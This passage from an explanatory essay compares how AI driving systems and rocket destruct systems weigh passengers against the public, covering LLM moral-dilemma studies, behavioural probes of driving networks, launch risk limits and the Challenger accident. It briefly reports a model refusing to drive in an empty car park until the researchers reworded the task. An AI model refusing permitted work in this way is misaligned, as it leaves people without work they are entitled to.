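| People | 0.1 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 75% |
| o1-mini | 0.1 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.4 | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 | −0.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 0.7 | 85% |

Many models favoured pedestrians far more than people do, and others favoured passengers. An update to Gemini 1.5 Flash completely reversed its preference. A carmaker that relied on such a model could unintentionally change whom its cars protect by installing a new version.

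Companies have since replaced all these models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations and found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, came closer to the human pattern. The improvement is slow, about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. The measure also combines nine factors, so a model could come closer overall while moving further away on passengers and pedestrians.

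Language models also lack the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found in people. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) ran two of their surveys on GPT-4o, 200 times each. In every run, the model judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger to save ten pedestrians. When asked to imagine a family member in the car, it rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 66 out of 100, and one that protects its passengers at 14. People's averages were about 27 and 46. The model would not ride in either car, so its answers are closer to an onlooker's than a buyer's.

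These answers are not reliable predictions of driving, partly because small changes in wording can reverse them. When Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, relabelled the two cases "(A)" and "(B)" for the model Llama 2, nearly all its preferences flipped, because it now chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer.

A written dilemma also states who is in danger and what each action will do, whereas a car has to work these out from images in a fraction of a second. A model that gives the right answer in words may also not act on it. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a 127-metre course of cones. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. Two of the others correctly explained their mistakes after each failure but then drove much as before. Astra had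 refused to drive, even in an empty car park, until the researchers reworded the task.

### Working out priorities from behaviour

Roff argues that the public should question the engineers who choose a system's objectives. When the system is a network that copies drivers, its engineers may not know what priorities it has learned, but anyone who can run the software in a simulator can estimate them.

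Suppose the car can brake in its lane, which endangers a pedestrian, or steer into a barrier, which endangers its passenger. The tester keeps the passenger's risk at the barrier at 0.10 and moves the pedestrian closer in small steps, so that the pedestrian's risk from braking rises. If braking adds no risk for the passenger and the barrier adds none for the pedestrian, the point where the car switches to the barrier reveals the passenger's weight:

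w = pedestrian's risk / passenger's risk

A car that switches when the pedestrian's risk reaches 0.30 behaves as if its passenger counted three times as much as the pedestrian. The tester can then change only the pedestrian's skin colour or age, or replace the pedestrian with a cyclist, and check whether the car still switches at the same risk.

The result reflects both the network's priorities and how it perceives danger. If the network underestimates the pedestrian's danger by half, its real weight is 1.5, not 3. The pedestrian is in the same danger either way, but the engineers would need to fix a different problem.

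*CARE Drive* (2026) applies a similar method to models that take in images and text. In its test, a car is behind a cyclist, and experts recommend overtaking. The model stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs when its instructions included no reasons, so the researchers added human reasons to see which ones changed its decision. Thirty runs are enough to detect a common behaviour but could easily miss a rare one, since a model that overtook 5% of the time would have about a one in five chance of not overtaking in any of them.

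Everyday trade-offs, such as the gap a car leaves beside a cyclist, are the best place to start testing, because the network has learned from many examples of them. In a dilemma crash, an irrelevant detail such as the weather might change what the car does, so the tester should repeat each scene while varying many such details.

Tesla already has a simulator that could do much of this. It is a second neural network that generates what all eight cameras would record as the car moves. Engineers replayed a case in which a car had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog until the human driver intervened, and confirmed that a newer driving network moved away. They could replay the same scene with a different pedestrian. However, Tesla trained the simulator on the same collection of recordings, so its version of a rare crash may be unreliable too.

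Outsiders can use this method only if Tesla gives them access or a regulator requires it to. Otherwise they can buy a car and test it on a closed course with dummies, as Thatcham Research did after the Uber crash. Track testing is slower and allows far fewer repetitions, but it tests the software that customers use.

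## Rocket destruct systems: machines that put people on the ground first

Published rules for rockets launched from the United States limit the danger to people on the ground, and most large rockets carry equipment that ends the flight if it threatens those people. With a driving network trained on human drivers, engineers may have to run tests to find out whose safety it favours.

A rocket that veers off course can carry tonnes of propellant into a town within seconds. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that every major vehicle flown from the Cape Canaveral area in Florida had carried explosives to destroy it in flight. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a flight safety system as one that ends a flight in a controlled way, either by breaking up the vehicle or by shutting down its engines so that it can land or abort safely.

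### How the software decides

The main thing to watch is the point where the rocket would hit the ground if its engines stopped now. Over flat ground, and ignoring air resistance, the distance to that point is

d = v (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where h is the rocket's height, v its horizontal speed, u its upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 10 km up, moving at 300 metres per second horizontally and 400 upwards, would land about 30.5 km ahead. If it then gains 100 metres per second of horizontal speed over five seconds and keeps climbing at the same rate, the impact point moves about 13 km further on. Real systems also allow for wind, air resistance and the spread of the debris.

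Before launch, engineers set limits that the rocket may not cross and load them into its computers. During flight, an autonomous system compares the rocket's position and velocity with those limits. If the rocket crosses one, the system cuts thrust or fires the charges without human approval. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the only such system the US Space Force had approved combines a common core program with a data file for each mission.

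Automation became attractive because officers on the ground have so little time to decide whether to destroy a rocket. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an officer has about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and may destroy a rocket needlessly.

The federal rules in eCFR's *Safety Requirements* also require the system to end the flight if the tracking data becomes invalid and the rocket could go on to cross a limit. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, drove on after it lost track of the woman it had hit. Under the rules, engineers must set the limits so that ending a flight does not put the public at more risk than letting it continue, as it might if the debris would fall on a city.

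A destruct system can protect people on the ground only if its command works. When SpaceX's uncrewed Starship failed in April 2023, its autonomous system issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", Aerospace America reported.

### How much danger the public may face

An operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed 1 in 1 million. People working for other operators at the launch site may face somewhat more risk. These limits do not cover the people on board.

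NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) uses the same two figures for the public and defines a casualty as someone who dies or needs at least a night in hospital. For modelling, the threshold is an injury of grade 3 or above, as in the Munich planner's harm formula.

For falling debris, the basic calculation is

E = P₁AD₁ + P₂AD₂ + … + PₙADₙ

where P is the probability that debris falls on an area, D is the number of people per square kilometre there, and A is the total area in which the debris would injure anyone present. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, A is 0.002 square kilometres.

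| Where the debris falls | Probability | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, without a destruct system | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Town, with a destruct system that works 99.9% of the time | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| Countryside, in either case | 1 in 500 | 10 | 0.00004 |

Without the destruct system, the total is 0.00204, about 20 times the limit, so the rocket is not allowed to fly. With it, the total is 0.000042, less than half the limit.

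If the town has 10,000 people spread over 10 square kilometres, each of them faces a risk of one in five million even without the destruct system. That is well within the individual limit, so only the collective limit stops the launch. The individual limit matters more for somebody living alone near the launch pad. A risk of one in 100,000 to that person would be a tenth of the collective limit but ten times the individual limit.

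The figures reflect a judgement about what the public will tolerate. IAASS, an international association for space safety, recommended the same two limits in 2014. It wanted them to match those of other regulators after allowing for public "outrage", and to be low enough that nobody would expect a public casualty for many years.

These limits work as constraints. A limit of zero would keep every rocket on the ground, like the car that never leaves its garage.

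### The Shuttle's charges

The Space Shuttle carried astronauts in an orbiter, a winged craft attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The tank and both boosters had explosive charges that an Air Force officer on the ground could fire by radio. The officer was supposed to fire them only if the vehicle crossed its limits and the flight director in Houston judged that it was out of control. If the crew could still steer, the Shuttle was not supposed to be destroyed, even if it had crossed its limits.

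NASA approved destruct charges for the Space Shuttle in 1974, when the design included ejection seats. If the crew ejected, nobody would be left to steer, so NASA thought it needed a way to destroy the empty vehicle. But the seats could serve only two people, and in the first two minutes of flight they would have thrown the crew into the rocket exhaust. NASA deactivated the seats after four test flights but kept the charges, a choice the Rogers Commission called "an emotional and controversial decision".

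From then on, the crew had no way to escape while the boosters were burning. The orbiter could not safely detach then, because it would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently. Shutting down the boosters early would have strained the orbiter so much that it would have needed 19,600 pounds (8,900 kg) of strengthening. A detachable crew cabin might have added 30,000 pounds. NASA relied instead on the boosters not failing.

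On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked hot gas, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven astronauts died. The safety officer, Major Gerald Bieringer, was about to recommend doing nothing because everything seemed to have exploded. Then he saw on a video screen that a booster was flying steadily, and he thought it might endanger land or ships. He sent the command to arm the charges, waited about ten seconds, and sent the command to fire them about 110 seconds after launch.

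The charges did not cause the accident. Searchers recovered most of the charges on the tank, and none of those had exploded. The orbiter had already broken up when Bieringer destroyed the boosters, so he did not have to choose between the crew and the public.

The officer's rules had not prepared him for what he saw. They were based on the assumption that boosters that came loose early would tumble, which would have let analysts predict where they would land. His data displays did not help either, and he would not have sent the destruct commands without live television. The commission concluded that the boosters needed some kind of destruct system, but asked NASA and the Air Force to consider removing the charges from the tank, because the officer could not destroy one part without destroying the others.

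### Escape first, then destruction

In a 2023 standard for spacecraft that carry people, NASA requires that when a destruct command reaches the rocket, the vehicle automatically start the crew's escape and wait long enough for it to succeed before the charges go off. On Orion, the capsule used for the Artemis Moon missions, the escape motors are mounted above the crew to pull the capsule away from the rocket.

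The wait need not put the public in much more danger if the engines stop first. In the earlier example, five more seconds of thrust moved the impact point 13 km, but with the engines off it would hardly have moved. NASA's 2018 standard therefore advises designers to consider a separate command that stops the thrust without blowing up the vehicle. A solid-fuel booster is harder to stop, as the Shuttle's designers found. The federal rules require engineers to allow for delays when they set the limits. If the impact point could move 13 km towards a town during the wait, the limit has to be at least 13 km further from the town. Giving the crew time therefore means ending some flights that could have recovered.

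An escape system can remove the conflict between crew and public. Under the federal rules, one purpose of the limits is to keep any foreseeable failure that takes a rocket off course from causing more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control. In an invented example, a rocket with four people aboard goes off course and would cause 0.02 casualties on average if it flew on. The crew would have a 10% chance of surviving if it did, and a 95% chance if they had an escape capsule.

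| Response | Expected deaths on board | Expected casualties on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Let the rocket fly on | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Destroy it with the crew inside | 4 | 0 |
| Let the crew escape, then destroy it | 0.2 | 0 |

Without a capsule, letting the rocket fly on is the better choice under both the life-saving and the passenger-first objective, even if every casualty on the ground is a death. Destroying it would kill an average of 0.4 people on board to prevent 0.02 casualties on the ground, which makes sense only if a person on the ground counts more than 20 times as much as an astronaut. With a capsule, all three ways of ranking people lead to the same choice.

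NASA's 2018 standard describes the purpose of a safety system on a crewed flight as being "to protect the public while maximizing the likelihood of crew survival". This amounts to

maximise the crew's chance of survival, subject to public risk ≤ the limit

Once engineers have met the limit on risk to the public, they can use any freedom they have left to help the crew, even if some public risk remains.

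### When the charges go off by mistake

The system can also kill a crew that was in no danger. NASA (2023) warned in a bulletin that the commercial destruct systems companies were adapting from uncrewed rockets were "inadequate for flight crew safety". Their designers had focused on making sure the charges would fire when needed. An accidental explosion during an uncrewed flight threatens neither the public nor the workers at the launch site, so the Space Force did not require operators to monitor the safeguards against it after lift-off. On a crewed flight, such an explosion would happen without an abort, so the escape system would not have carried the crew away first.

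NASA's bulletin requires the destruct charges to stay safe after any two faults. NASA's 2024 article says that crewed flights must generally tolerate one fault, but that software for uncrewed rockets may destroy the vehicle after many kinds of unrecoverable error without any such fault tolerance. The article also tells designers to assess whether people should be able to monitor or override the system.

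Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. In the town example, the destruct system prevents about 0.002 casualties per launch. If four astronauts are on board and would all die if the system went off by accident, it is expected to kill more people than it saves once the chance of such an accident exceeds about one in 2,000. Engineers who put the public first therefore still have to work hard to protect the crew from the system.

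NASA accepts that risk rather than fly without the system. Shortly before Artemis II launched in April 2026, engineers fixed a fault that would have prevented controllers on the ground from sending the destruct signal to a rocket carrying four people. FOX 4's *Artemis II* reports that they tested the repair before the launch.

### What carries over to a car

Parts of this arrangement would work on a public street. A regulator could publish a limit on the risk that a car may impose on people outside it, just as the German ordinance and the EU regulation already prohibit prioritizing passengers over them. An independent safety system would also work in cars. NASA requires two separate sources of tracking data for a rocket with a destruct system, at least one of them independent of the guidance system. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have served as an independent safety system, but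 Uber had switched it off.

The launch limit of one casualty per 10,000 flights cannot simply be applied to cars, because cars make far more trips than rockets. At that rate, a robotaxi fleet making a million trips a week would injure 100 people a week. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles equal about 27 million ten-mile trips, for which the limit would have allowed about 2,700 casualties. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians over that distance.

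Consent is a bigger difference between rockets and autonomous vehicles. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* requires an acceptable level of safety for the general public, but informed consent for those on board. Astronauts are few and trained, and they know the rocket carries explosives. Germany's constitutional court rejected the idea that airline passengers consent to being shot down. A robotaxi rider is more like the airline passenger, and a child in the back seat cannot consent.

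Passengers and people on the ground also overlap much less at a launch. Hardly anyone in a town near Cape Canaveral will ever ride a rocket, so residents bear a risk for somebody else's trip. On a street, the same person may be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian in the afternoon, which makes it less obvious that passengers should always come second.

Operators can usually bring a rocket down where nobody is, because they launch over the sea and warn ships and aircraft to keep away. Ending the flight therefore nearly always makes the public safer, whereas a car has no action that reliably does so.

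A car also cannot move its passenger to safety before it hits a barrier. The nearest equivalents are seat belts, airbags and a strong car body, which protect people much less well at high speed.
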